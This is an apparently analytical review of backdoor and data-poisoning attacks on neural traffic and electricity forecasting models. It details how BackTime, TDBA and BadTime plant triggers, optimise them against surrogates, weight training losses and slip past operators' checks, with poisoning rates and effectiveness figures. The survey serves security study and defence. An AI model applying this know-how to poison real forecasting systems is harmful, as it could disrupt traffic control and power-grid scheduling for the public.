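# Threat models for data poisoning of forecasting systems: control of the data, the training process or the live inputs

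## How forecasting models are trained and where an attacker can interfere

Time series forecasting predicts later values of a measured quantity, such as traffic on a road over the next hour or tomorrow's electricity demand, from earlier ones. Forecasting models are now often neural networks, which learn from long records of many related series and predict all of them together. People and machines act on these forecasts. Roadside signs show predicted travel times, and grid operators plan around load forecasts. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of traffic lights, which several countries time with the help of data-driven forecasts. An attacker who manipulated those forecasts could cause widespread congestion.

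An attacker who wants a forecast to be wrong can interfere with the data the model learns from, the training run, or the readings the finished model receives in daily use. Security researchers call the first of these data poisoning. What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on which of the three they can reach.

### From the road to the forecast

Researchers test many of the attacks on data from California's freeways, where most of the sensors are wire loops in the pavement, one per lane, roughly every half-mile. *Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes how the readings get from the road to a database. A loop registers the change in inductance when a vehicle's metal passes over it. Every 30 seconds it reports how many vehicles passed (the flow) and what share of the time a vehicle was above it (the occupancy). A roadside controller box runs a set of loops and sends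 their readings to the district's traffic management centre, over anything from leased phone lines to optical fibre. A computer in the district then writes them to the centre's database and to a statewide archive, the Performance Measurement System (PeMS).

The data contain errors and gaps even without an attacker. Loop detectors get stuck, chatter or pick up signals from their neighbours, and communication lines fail. In 2007 the PeMS software judged each detector good or bad for a whole day at a time, and filled in missing or bad values with estimates. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that this test would never flag a moderate number of bad readings from an otherwise good detector. They were discussing broken hardware, but an attacker who forged only a moderate number of readings would benefit from the same gap.

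*Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, a page from California's transportation department (Caltrans), reports that the network has nearly 40,000 detectors. Anyone can apply for a free account and usually gets it within two business days. An attacker can therefore read years of this data without breaking into anything, though changing it would be harder.

Researchers mostly train on fixed extracts from the archive, which are shared as files. One of the most common, PEMS03, covers 358 detectors from September to November 2018 in 26,208 five-minute steps (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*). Whoever prepares such a file makes further changes to the data. In an earlier version of their dataset, Yin and colleagues filled gaps by copying the last value forward, then the next value backward, then writing zero, which left no way to tell a missing record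 from an empty road.

When a dataset comes from a public source, users can check their copy against it. *DeCo* (2026) compared PEMS03 with the PeMS records and found that the two agree almost exactly in 99.956% of the entries where PeMS reports a flow. Such a comparison could reveal edits to the PEMS03 file, but it would miss readings falsified before they reached PeMS, since both copies would hold the same false number. A utility's private load history usually has no public copy to check against.

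The operator or a contractor trains a model on the stored data, tests it on later data not used in training, and deploys it. The model then uses the latest readings from the live feed to issue a new forecast every few minutes. The live feed and the stored data often come from the same sensors, so a false reading from a roadside sensor can distort the current forecast and, if the operator later retrains on the stored data, the next model as well.

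### Windows, and how far one altered reading spreads

A dataset of this kind is a table X with one row per time step and one column per channel, a channel being a single series such as one detector's flow. The model has a history length L and a forecast length H. At time t it reads the last L rows and predicts the next H:

history: X[t − L : t]  target: X[t : t + H]

where X[a : b] means rows a up to b − 1. Short-term traffic forecasting usually sets L = H = 12, so the model reads one hour and predicts one hour.

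Each training example is a window, which consists of a history and the stretch that follows it. The training software slides the window along the table one step at a time and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average gap between forecast and target. Researchers split the table by time, as in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), so that no window crosses the boundary between training and test data. Using the first 60% of PEMS03 for training gives about 15,700 windows, nearly one for every training row.

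The correct answers in these examples come from the series itself, so nobody labels them by hand. The answer for the window that ends at noon is whatever the series records between noon and one o'clock, so an attacker who edits the series also edits the answers. In image recognition, a person or a program attaches a label such as "stop sign" to each picture, and an attacker who can alter pictures but not labels has a harder job. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists control over labels separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but this separation mostly disappears in forecasting.

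The overlap between windows also multiplies every edit. Each window covers L + H consecutive rows, so a single row falls inside L + H windows as they slide past it. With L = H = 12, one altered reading enters 24 training windows: 12 in which it is part of the future to predict, and 12 in which it is part of the history. Every further altered row next to it adds one more window. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, give the general count for an altered stretch of k steps, which holds away from the ends of the series:

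affected windows = L + H + k − 1

Lin and colleagues plant a four-step pattern followed by a seven-step false continuation, so k = 11 and each planting alters 34 windows. Only one of these has the whole pattern in its history and the whole continuation in its future. Six more have the whole pattern and part of the continuation in their history, with the rest of the continuation in their future. In the other 27, the altered rows are in less useful positions, for example with the pattern itself among the values to predict. A small edit therefore changes many training examples, but the attacker cannot limit it to the useful ones.

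### Three different attacks

The crudest form of poisoning makes a model's forecasts consistently less accurate or biases them in one direction. If an attacker raises the figures in a utility's load history, a model fitted to that history will tend to predict too much demand. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, study this problem for electricity load, where an attacker would aim to disrupt power system scheduling. Statisticians have long had regression methods that tolerate a few extreme values, but Song and Wang note that many of these methods fail when a deliberate attack corrupts a large share of the data. Constant errors also create a risk for the attacker, because they give the model's operator a reason to investigate.

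In a backdoor attack, the model forecasts normally until a particular short pattern, the trigger, appears in its input history. The model then predicts a false future that the attacker chose in advance, the target pattern. To plant this link, the attacker can write the trigger followed by the target pattern at many points in the training series, so that the model learns to predict the target pattern after the trigger. Ordinary testing may well miss the backdoor because the test data do not contain the trigger.

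The last kind of attack, which security researchers call evasion, leaves training untouched and feeds a correctly trained model false readings that exploit its normal sensitivities. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that forecast household power use. The attacker cannot alter the training data or the model's parameters, but knows the model and makes small changes to incoming readings. By choosing when to make these changes, the attacker multiplied prediction error by up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. That figure counts error only at the attacked steps, so the average over a whole day would be lower. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) applies the same idea to a grid operator's load forecasts, where false external inputs affect decisions about restoring power after an outage.

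Evasion matters for judging backdoors because it is the easier alternative. An attacker who can already write to the live feed can do damage without poisoning anything. A backdoor adds control, since a brief trigger of a known shape should produce a forecast of a known shape.

Researchers score backdoors with two mean absolute errors, each the average size of the gap between a forecast and a reference. Clean error compares forecasts from ordinary inputs with what really happened. Triggered error compares forecasts from inputs that contain the trigger with the attacker's target pattern, so a low triggered error means that the attack works. Lin and colleagues trained three model designs on untouched PEMS03 data and found an average clean error of 17.27 vehicles per step and an average triggered error of 35.62. A successful backdoor lowers the triggered error from this baseline and leaves the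 clean error roughly unchanged.

Neither number means much alone. If the target pattern resembles real traffic, triggered error will be low even when the attack has failed. Conversely, *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences against backdoors appeared to raise triggered error only because they had made the model worse at forecasting in general.

### What a threat model has to spell out

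A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows, can read and can change, and when. Papers on forecasting attacks differ on all of these points, and a reader who looks only at the error figures will miss most of the differences.

The attacker's goal may be general damage, a constant bias, or one specific false forecast on chosen channels. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim's model, meaning its design, its parameters and how the victim trains it. A "white-box" attacker knows all of this and a "black-box" attacker knows little or none of it, but the labels can mislead. For example, the attacker in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) is black-box in the sense that they do not know the victim's architecture, but they have full access to the training dataset.

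That access matters because designing a good trigger usually requires a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains privately to test which poison works. The attacker needs to read a great deal of data to train a surrogate, but doesn't need to change it. How hard that data is to get depends on the setting. Anyone with an account can get PeMS's historical data. For streaming systems such as power forecasting, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues call access to the full history often unrealistic, since operators typically keep it in secure systems, and they assume their attacker can read only a recent portion of it.

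An attacker who poisons a stored file can take months and can see what followed every point in the series, but one who writes to a live feed must choose each false value before the moment it describes. After that moment, the forecasting system will already have the true reading. Lin and colleagues build this limit into their attack by letting the trigger depend only on data that already exist.

Studies disagree most about the attacker's write access, which takes three forms. With dataset-level control, the attacker can change the training data, but the victim trains the model. The attacker in Obioma and colleagues' tests has this kind of control and can train surrogate models, but cannot alter the victim's training or intervene once the series has been delivered. With full training control, the attacker can change the data and also run or alter the training procedure. This can happen when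 a victim hands training to an outside platform, as *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes. It can also happen when a victim downloads a ready-made model from an untrusted source, one of two cases in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which studies models that classify series rather than forecast them. With live-input control, the attacker can change some of the readings that a deployed model receives.

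To use a backdoor of the kind in these papers, an attacker must first plant it through the dataset or the training run, and later write the trigger into the live input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. An attacker who can plant a backdoor may be unable to trigger it. Someone who slips a poisoned file into a public repository has no control over the detectors on a particular freeway, and a dishonest training contractor may never see the client's live feed. An insider at the company that operates the sensors might have both kinds of access.

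Published threat models do not always state that the attacker needs write access to the live inputs. Lin and colleagues list only changes to the training dataset among their attacker's capabilities, but they define the attacker's goals for inputs that already contain a trigger, which requires live write access. Xiang and colleagues are more explicit. Their attacker tampers with a few sensors or smart meters, falsifies readings in transit, or compromises a data feed further upstream.

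Nguyen and colleagues design their defence against an attacker who edits the training series, a threat model they take from Lin and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who also controls the training run but can alter only a few live variables. Which attacker is more realistic depends on whether it is easier to corrupt a forecaster's data than to control its training, and on how much of the live input each attacker has to control.

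## Poisoning only the training data

An attacker who controls only the dataset must create the whole backdoor by altering the training data. Lin and colleagues published BackTime, the first attack of this kind on models that forecast many channels at once. Later attacks reuse much of it.

### How BackTime builds a poisoned dataset

The attacker first chooses which channels to attack and what false forecast the model should produce for them. In their main tests, Lin and colleagues used a cone-shaped target pattern that rises from the current level and returns to it over seven steps. They also tried a pattern that keeps rising and one that rises and then falls below its starting point.

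To choose when to plant the poison, the attacker trains an ordinary model on the clean data and picks the time steps where its error is largest. Lin and colleagues found this rule with a small experiment on PEMS03. They sorted the time steps into ten groups by a clean model's forecast error, planted the same crude trigger and target pattern throughout one group at a time, and trained a new model on each resulting dataset. The attack worked better in the groups where the clean model's error was larger. A likely reason is that the recent past is a poor guide to the future at these time steps, so there is less of an existing pattern for the poison to override.

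A small neural network then generates a trigger for each chosen moment. It first scores how similar each pair of attacked channels is, using only the slow movements, such as trends and daily cycles, in each channel's entire training series. A second component takes as input the six steps before the trigger on all attacked channels, shares information between similar ones, and outputs four trigger values per channel. Lin and colleagues reason that a trigger that works on one detector should also work on another with similar traffic.

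The attacker writes the trigger and the target pattern one after the other. If b is the last genuine reading before the trigger, g the trigger and p the target pattern, the edit at time t is:

X[t − 4 : t] = b + g  X[t : t + 7] = b + p

Lin and colleagues cap the trigger at 0.2 standard deviations of the training data and the target pattern at 0.4. They had to build the trigger cap into the generator, because the generator otherwise kept producing larger triggers, which models learn more easily. They also push the four trigger values to sum to roughly zero, so that the trigger looks like ordinary jitter.

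These caps limit how far the false values stray from b, but the false values can still be far from the true ones. On five-minute traffic data, one planting overwrites 55 minutes of readings. If traffic doubles during that time, the attacker replaces a steep climb with a nearly flat line, and the edit is much larger than 0.4 standard deviations. This probably happens often, since a model's worst forecasts tend to come when traffic is changing quickly.

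The hardest step is designing a trigger for a model that does not exist yet. The victim will train on the poisoned data, so every change to the trigger also changes the model that has to respond to it. Lin and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another. Let X′ be the poisoned table, f the forecasting model and θ its parameters:

attacker: choose g to minimise the average over t of β(t) · A( f(X′[t − L : t]; θ*), X′[t : t + H] )

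victim: θ* is the θ that minimises the average over t of C( f(X′[t − L : t]; θ), X′[t : t + H] )

The victim's line describes ordinary training, in which the victim minimises the forecast error C over all windows without knowing that some contain false data. In the attacker's line, A measures the gap between the trained model's forecast and the planted future. The weight β(t) limits the attacker's line to the windows that matter for the backdoor. It is zero unless the whole trigger lies in the history, and otherwise it equals the share of the target pattern that still lies in the future. One planting alters 34 windows, but only seven count, with weights falling from 1 to 1/7.

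An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate trigger. Lin and colleagues instead use a forecasting network called FEDformer as a surrogate. They first train it on clean data until it forecasts reasonably well. They then alternate between training it further on the current poisoned data and holding it fixed while adjusting the trigger generator to move the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern. The attacker then writes the final triggers into the table and hands it over.

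### How well it works

Lin and colleagues poisoned 30% of channels at 3% of time steps in five datasets, then trained three forecasting networks on each. The PEMS03 errors with the trigger present are below, in vehicles per five-minute step (lower means a stronger attack). The models trained on clean data were given no trigger.

| Victim model | Clean-trained | Random trigger | BackTime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
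| TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |

BackTime halved the average triggered error, while clean error rose only from 17.27 to 18.23. But much of that reduction depends little on BackTime's design. In the column for random triggers, the attacker draws one trigger at random, plants it at random times, and still gets three quarters of the improvement. For FEDformer and Autoformer, almost any consistent signal followed by the target pattern seems to be enough.

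The random trigger failed on TimesNet, however, while BackTime's worked fairly well even though Lin and colleagues had optimised it against FEDformer. Their results on PEMS04, another Californian traffic dataset, look similar in that the random trigger beat BackTime's on FEDformer (16.67 against 25.92) but lost badly on TimesNet (46.27 against 25.66). The learned trigger's main benefit may be that it works on models the attacker has not seen.

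Obioma and colleagues later reran BackTime on five datasets and six model designs, with a measure that is easier to interpret. They counted a triggered forecast as a success if it was closer to the target pattern than to what really happened, and on average 79.5% were. Some forecasts land near the target by chance, so they subtracted each model's success rate without the trigger, which averaged 15.1%. They call the difference, 64.4 percentage points, the implanted effect. Models trained on clean data also reacted to the trigger, with an effect of 11.5 points, so the poison accounts for most but not all of the effect.

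The same tests cast some doubt on the idea that a backdoored model forecasts normally until someone triggers it. On a dataset of customers' electricity use, models trained on clean data had an average error of 369 on clean inputs, while those trained on data poisoned with BackTime had an average error of 611. An operator who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice the difference.

### TDBA, DEBA-MTS and IFBA

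BackTime's target pattern starts immediately after the trigger, at the same moment in every attacked channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* presents TDBA, an attack that removes both restrictions. In the paper's motivating example, an attacker who triggers the backdoor at 18:00 might want false congestion to appear on the main highway an hour later and around metro stations two and a half hours later.

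In TDBA, each attacked channel has its own delay, and the attacker inserts the target pattern that many steps after the trigger. The trigger has to encode the delay so that the model can start the pattern in the right place. The trigger generator therefore receives a small bell curve for each channel, centred on the intended starting point. The attacker's optimisation also gives less weight to long delays and penalises changes to the forecast outside the target pattern.

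The delays in the tests are much shorter than in the example. The models forecast 12 steps and the pattern takes up seven of them, so it can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes on the traffic data.

TDBA's attacker also works without knowing the victim's architecture. This is a small change from BackTime, which Lin and colleagues had already tested on two architectures other than their surrogate's. The TDBA experiments use the same surrogate and the same three victim models.

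On PEMS03, the better of TDBA's two versions had an average error of 17.21 at the attacked positions, compared with 22.04 for BackTime. A much simpler method had an error of 18.61. It finds places in the real data that resemble the target pattern and uses the readings just before them as triggers. TDBA's advantage over BackTime was far larger on weather data, where its error was 3.48 compared with BackTime's 23.22.

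These comparisons leave out models trained on clean data, which Obioma and colleagues included in their own tests. They found an average implanted effect of 0.185 for TDBA, but its trigger had an effect of 0.207 on clean models. Poisoning raised the success rate with the trigger from 0.489 to 0.540, but it raised the rate without a trigger by more, from about 0.28 to 0.355. Averaged over these datasets and models, TDBA's poison therefore biased forecasts towards the target pattern in general and did not make the trigger more effective.

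Two more attacks from 2026, DEBA-MTS and IFBA, differ from BackTime mainly in where the attacker puts the poison. In DEBA-MTS, as Obioma and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it. The attacker picks channels and stretches of time by the error in the rebuilt data, and plants one fixed trigger with BackTime's target pattern. In IFBA, the attacker picks channels and times by how consistent their frequency content is, and a recurrent network generates triggers to suit the context.

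Obioma and colleagues tested DEBA-MTS and IFBA on FEDformer, and both attacks worked. Across five datasets, the implanted effect ranged from 0.600 to 0.998 for DEBA-MTS and from 0.577 to 0.961 for IFBA. On PEMS03, DEBA-MTS with its fixed trigger reached 0.795, about the same as BackTime's 0.806. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that a random trigger works well on FEDformer.

### How much data a 3% poisoning rate alters

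Most of these tests poison 3% of time steps and 30% of channels. For PEMS03, Lin and colleagues list the same 358 detectors and 26,208 time steps as Yin and colleagues, and they train on the first 60% of those steps.

| Quantity | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Readings in the whole file | 358 × 26,208 = 9,382,464 |
| Steps in the training part | 15,724 (about 55 days) |
| Readings in the training part | 358 × 15,724 = 5,629,192 |
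| Attacked detectors (30%) | 107 |
| Plantings (3% of training steps) | 471 |
| Altered readings per planting | (4 + 7) × 107 = 1,177 |
| Altered readings in total | 471 × 1,177 = 554,367 |

The attacker rewrites over half a million readings, or about 10% of the training data. For each attacked detector, the share is a third, since 471 plantings of 11 steps cover 5,181 of its 15,724 training steps. The 3% figure includes only the moments at which a planting occurs, not how long each one lasts. The attacker falsifies 107 detectors at once, nearly nine times a day, for 55 minutes each time, over almost eight weeks.

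This total assumes that no two plantings overlap. The true figure for BackTime is probably somewhat lower, because a model's worst forecasts tend to cluster and overlapping plantings alter fewer readings in total.

The effect on the training windows is larger still. Each planting alters 34 windows, so 471 plantings make 16,014 alterations, slightly more than the 15,701 windows in the training data. If the attacker spread the plantings evenly, every training window would contain at least one false reading, but only 3,297 (471 × 7) would have the whole trigger in the history and some of the target pattern in the future.

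TDBA writes the same amount of data but spreads it across more detectors. *Beyond Immediate Activation* describes drawing a new random 30% of channels for each planting. The 471 plantings would together reach all 358 detectors, so the attacker would need write access to every one.

### What dataset-level control still assumes

Leaving the victim's training alone makes this attacker sound weak. But the published attacks rely on several other powers:

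- The attacker can read the whole clean series. BackTime needs it to train the surrogate, to find the moments with the largest errors, and to compare channels over their full length.
- The attacker can edit any moment after the fact. A forecast's error is known only once the forecast period has passed, so the attacker has to go back and rewrite readings that are already in the record.
- The attacker can write the answers as well as the inputs. In forecasting, this comes with the ability to edit a series, and it may matter more than the trigger does. Obioma and colleagues planted BackTime's false continuations in PEMS03 and left the triggers out of the training data. When they later showed the trained model a trigger, the implanted effect was still 0.745, compared with 0.806 for the complete poison.
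- Nobody cleans the data afterwards. When Obioma and colleagues replaced the training targets of suspicious channels before training, BackTime's average implanted effect fell from 0.644 to 0.013.
- The attacker can guess how the victim will use the data. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the surrogate and the victim both read 12 steps and forecast 12. The poison also has to fall in the part that the victim trains on, since false readings in the test data would show up as forecast errors.

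Someone who poisons a public dataset before releasing it, or who uploads a doctored copy, has nearly all of this. They have the full file, so they can change September's values after seeing November's, and they can change the values that follow a trigger as easily as the trigger itself. They can also guess the training setup, because most users of PEMS03 will follow research convention and train on the first 60% of the data with 12-step windows.

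Attackers cannot stop users from checking the data. The poison would change up to 5.9% of the entries in PEMS03, far above the 0.044% mismatch in *DeCo*'s comparison with PeMS, so anyone who repeated that comparison would see the problem immediately. The attack depends on users trusting the file without checking it, as they often do.

An attacker who tampers with sensors has much less access. They can still read the network's history where it is public, as in California. They can also set the values the model learns to predict, because controlling a detector for 55 minutes lets them send the trigger and then the target pattern. A comparison with the archive would not expose them.

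However, this attacker cannot go back and change earlier data, so they cannot choose moments the way BackTime does. They would have to predict the difficult moments or pick moments at random. Lin and colleagues' random baseline suggests that picking at random makes the attack weaker but still effective, at least on some models.

Scale is a bigger obstacle, because the standard setting needs 107 detectors acting together. When Obioma and colleagues kept BackTime's target pattern but planted it at different times in different channels, the implanted effect on PEMS03 fell from 0.806 to 0.083. An attacker who had compromised a hundred detectors but could not coordinate them would therefore gain very little. Any attacker would also have to keep poisoning the data for weeks, get past the operator's checks for faulty detectors, and wait for the operator to retrain on the poisoned data.

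The benchmark results therefore apply to an attacker who edits a stored file. They are much weaker evidence about one who tampers with equipment on the road, even though both attacks count as poisoning the training data.

### Lower poisoning rates, other models and longer forecasts

Lin and colleagues found that BackTime still worked on PEMS03 with half as many plantings, so some of the half a million edits were unnecessary. Attacking more channels strengthened the attack at first, then weakened it. The researchers suggest that extra channels supply more poison but also make the relationships between channels harder for the trigger generator to learn.

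Obioma and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison, using FEDformer as the target model. On PEMS03, reducing the poisoning rate from 3% to 1% of time steps lowered the implanted effect from 0.806 to 0.681. The 1% attack inserted the poison 157 times and altered about 185,000 readings. Keeping the rate at 3% but attacking only 10% of the channels gave an effect of 0.578. Combining the 1% rate with the 10% channel limit reduced the altered readings to about 62,000 and the effect to 0.113.

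The effect recovered to 0.586 when the attacker made the same two cuts but timed the plantings for moments when the attacked detectors were already moving together. On the electricity data, the two cuts alone still left an effect of 0.890. How much poison an attacker needs evidently depends on the dataset and on how carefully they place the poison, so a low poisoning rate does not by itself make a dataset safe.

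The victim model's architecture matters at least as much. Obioma and colleagues built a separate BackTime poison for each of their six model designs, which gives the attacker more knowledge than a black-box setting would allow. Averaged over the five datasets, the implanted effect was 0.709 for PatchTST, 0.678 for TimesNet and 0.642 for Autoformer. It was only 0.112 for Informer, an older design, even though the attacker had tailored the poison to it.

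The outcome is less predictable when the attacker cannot tailor the poison to the victim's model. Obioma and colleagues trained several model designs on the same PEMS04 data, poisoned with DEBA-MTS. The implanted effect was 0.784 for iTransformer, 0.600 for FEDformer and 0.344 for Autoformer, and slightly below zero for Informer and PatchTST. An attacker who releases a poisoned file without knowing who will use it might therefore get a strong backdoor or none.

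All of these results concern forecasts of 12 steps, which is an hour of traffic. Many users need to look further ahead. Xiang and colleagues ran BackTime on longer forecasts as a comparison for their own attack, BadTime. They used ETTh1, a dataset of hourly load and oil temperature readings from a Chinese power grid, on which 96 steps is four days and 720 steps is a month. With TimesNet as the victim, the triggered errors were as follows (on a different scale from the traffic figures):

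| Steps forecast | Clean-trained | BackTime | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 4% |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 9% |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 14% |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 11% |

BackTime cut triggered error by around half on 12-step traffic forecasts, but here it barely moved the forecasts towards the target. Xiang and colleagues argue that a short trigger's influence fades over a long forecast, and that a small amount of poisoned data has little effect among so many clean values.

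On 96-step forecasts, BackTime reduced the average triggered error by about 7%, from 0.725 to 0.673, across all 42 combinations of seven datasets and six models. The effect varied widely between models. With Autoformer, the error was slightly higher than for clean-trained models. With TSMixer, one of the simpler designs, it fell by 23%, and on ETTh1 that model's error dropped from 1.009 to 0.547. BackTime can therefore work on longer forecasts, but not reliably.

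These numbers are limited evidence because they come from the developers of a competing attack, who had no particular incentive to tune BackTime for a task it was not designed for. They also write that BackTime poisons the samples whose forecasts are already closest to the target pattern, whereas Lin and colleagues, who designed it, choose the moments with the largest errors. If the developers' code followed their description, they tested a different attack.

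The tests also changed several things besides the length of the forecast. Xiang and colleagues attacked one channel per dataset instead of 30% of the channels, and used a target pattern that covers 55% of the forecast (52 steps at the shortest setting and 396 at the longest). They did not test this setup on 12-step forecasts, so it is hard to say how much of BackTime's weakness comes from the longer forecast and how much from the single target channel. BadTime did far better under the same conditions, with errors between 0.336 and 0.505 when the trigger was present, but its attacker also controls the training run.

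## Controlling the whole training process

An attacker who runs the training can do everything a dataset attacker can. They can also choose which errors the training penalises, alter individual training examples without changing the stored series, and keep adjusting the backdoor until it works. They don't have to guess the victim's model because they train it themselves.

The main forecasting attack of this kind is BadTime, which Xiang and colleagues published in August 2025. The numbers below come from a version revised by October 2026. In their scenario, a victim uploads data, a model design and a training schedule to an outside platform and gets a trained model back. The attacker can change the data and the training but doesn't change the model's design, because the victim might notice.

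### How BadTime works

In the default test, the model takes four days of hourly readings from ETTh1, the seven-channel power grid dataset, and forecasts the next four. The attacker wants the forecast for one channel to follow a hump-shaped target pattern for the first 52 of its 96 steps.

The attacker poisons 10% of the training windows. In some, the target channel's real future already looks like the hump, so a slight trigger is enough. In the others, the real future looks as little like the hump as possible, which forces the model to rely on the trigger. If the attacker used only one group, the model could learn to associate the hump with whatever those windows have in common.

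Next, the attacker chooses which channels will carry the trigger. In BackTime, these are the same channels whose forecasts the attacker wants to falsify. Xiang and colleagues argue that this makes the attack easier to discover, since anyone who investigates a strange forecast will look at that channel's recent history. Their attacker instead trains a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each channel when predicting another. The attacker then picks the channels with the most influence on the target. By default, the trigger covers 14 steps in each of two channels.

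A change in one channel may take hours to show up in another. For each trigger channel i, the attacker therefore looks for the delay δ at which its earlier readings best match the target channel's later ones:

delay for channel i = the δ from 1 to 96 that maximises corr( xᵢ(t − δ), x_target(t) )

That channel's part of the trigger starts δ steps before the forecast begins. To set the trigger's initial shape, the attacker finds the point in the real data where the target channel most closely resembled the hump, then copies the trigger channels' values at the matching delays.

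The attacker then blends the trigger into the poisoned windows, writes the hump into their targets, and trains the model on these and the clean windows. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), the attacker freezes the model and adjusts the trigger to steer it better, penalizing sudden jumps and values outside a channel's normal range. BadTime's victim receives the same model that the attacker fitted the trigger to, whereas BackTime's attacker can only fit the trigger to a surrogate.

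The extra computation is manageable. On one H100 graphics processor, an epoch took 10.7 seconds instead of 6.1 on ETTh1, and 391 seconds instead of 139 on an electricity dataset with 321 channels. The attacker does the extra computation during training, and the finished model runs as fast as a model trained without the attack.

### Why the separate loss terms need training control

Training minimises a quantity called the loss. In BadTime it has three terms:

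model loss = α₁ · C + α₂ · P_target + α₃ · P_other

C is the forecast error on clean windows. P_target is the error on the target channel in poisoned windows, where the hump replaces part of the true future. P_other is the error on the other channels in those windows, measured against their true values, and it discourages side effects.

All three terms measure error in the same way, so splitting them may look like a formality. But when Xiang and colleagues merged them, the model ignored the link between trigger and hump at low poisoning rates, and the attack failed. A rough calculation for the default case suggests why. An ordinary loss averages the error over every window, channel and forecast step, and the hump occupies only a small part of that total:

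0.10 of windows × 1/7 of channels × 52/96 of steps ≈ 0.8%

When the loss has separate terms, the attacker sets α₂ to 0.4 out of a total weight of 2.4, or about 17%. P_target also covers the 44 steps after the hump, which keep their true values, so the hump gets about 9% of the total weight. That is still around 12 times its share of the ordinary loss. These percentages describe the weighting rather than how much the model learns from each part, since large errors have more effect than small ones.

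An attacker who controls only the dataset can't set these weights, because the dataset contains only readings and the victim's software treats them all alike. Even if the attacker poisoned every window, the hump would make up only 7.7% of the ordinary loss. On the electricity data, where the attacker targets one channel of 321, the hump's share would be 0.017% at the default poisoning rate and 0.17% at most.

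This problem is less severe in BackTime's own tests, because the attack targets 30% of the channels and its target pattern fills seven of the 12 forecast steps. Calculated the same way, the false values make up about 2% of the ordinary loss on PEMS03. This may help explain why BackTime works in its own tests but performs poorly in Xiang and colleagues' tests.

Controlling the training process also avoids the problem of overlapping windows. Someone who writes a 52-step hump into a stored series alters 96 + 96 + 52 − 1 = 243 training windows, most of them in ways that don't help the attack. The attacker in BadTime edits each window separately as the training program uses it, so changing an hour in one window leaves that hour unchanged in the others.

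Finally, the attacker can check the results and try again. Xiang and colleagues adjusted the weight on the backdoor for each dataset and model until the attack was strong and ordinary forecasts were still good. An attacker who controls only the data can do this only with a surrogate model and hope that the victim's model behaves similarly.

### How well BadTime works

BadTime had the lowest triggered error in all 42 combinations of dataset and model. The table gives the average over the datasets for each model.

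| Victim model | Clean-trained | BackTime | BadTime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoformer | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.400 |
| Mamba | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.332 |
| TimesNet | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.265 |
| iTransformer | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.189 |
| TSMixer | 0.788 | 0.609 | 0.304 |
| TimeMixer | 0.700 | 0.565 | 0.237 |
| All 42 settings | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.288 |

On average, triggered error was 57% lower than with BackTime, while clean error was 0.7% higher than for clean-trained models. A victim who tested the model on ordinary data would therefore see almost nothing wrong. The advantage over BackTime was sometimes smaller. For TSMixer on ETTh2, a similar power grid dataset, triggered error was 0.617, compared with 0.717 for BackTime.

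BadTime is more precise than the remaining error suggests. Xiang and colleagues compare the whole forecast with the hump followed by 44 steps of real data, so even a perfect backdoor would show ordinary forecast error on those 44 steps. For TimesNet on ETTh1, a clean-trained model's error on the target channel works out at about 0.38. If the last 44 steps are typical, they account for roughly 0.17 of BadTime's triggered error of 0.336.

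Longer forecasts weakened the attack only moderately. Compared with a clean-trained TimesNet on ETTh1, BadTime lowered triggered error by 57% for 96-step forecasts, 45% for 192, 48% for 336 and 47% for 720. BackTime lowered it by at most 14%. In the 720-step test, 28 altered readings shifted the forecast towards a false pattern lasting 396 hours, or more than two weeks.

Xiang and colleagues also found that the attack still worked with 1% of the training windows poisoned. In an ordinary loss, the hump's share would fall below 0.08% at that rate. With separate terms, α₂ stays the same however few windows the attacker poisons, although the model has fewer poisoned examples to learn from.

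Attacking more channels was harder. When the number of target channels on ETTh1 rose from one to five, the triggered error rose from 0.336 to 0.512. The shape of the false forecast mattered less, with errors of 0.375 for an upward trend and 0.378 for a rise followed by a fall.

### How much of the gain comes from training control?

BadTime and BackTime differ in both trigger and training, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. The best evidence comes from tests in which Xiang and colleagues replaced one part of BadTime at a time. They used TimesNet on ETTh1 and averaged three runs of each version.

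| Version of the attack | Triggered error |
| --- | --- |
| Full BadTime | 0.312 |
| Poisoned windows chosen at random | 0.408 |
| Trigger placed at random times | 0.435 |
| Trigger copied from real data, never optimised | 0.502 |
| Random trigger, never optimised | 0.525 |
| Standard backdoor loss | 0.561 |
| Trigger channels chosen at random | 0.589 |
| BackTime | 0.750 |
| Clean-trained model | 0.781 |

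Choosing the channels, the delays and the moments to poison requires only read access to the data, so a dataset attacker could do all three, although edits at the chosen moments would also change neighbouring windows. They could also optimise the trigger, but only against a surrogate model, and they could not control the weighted loss terms.

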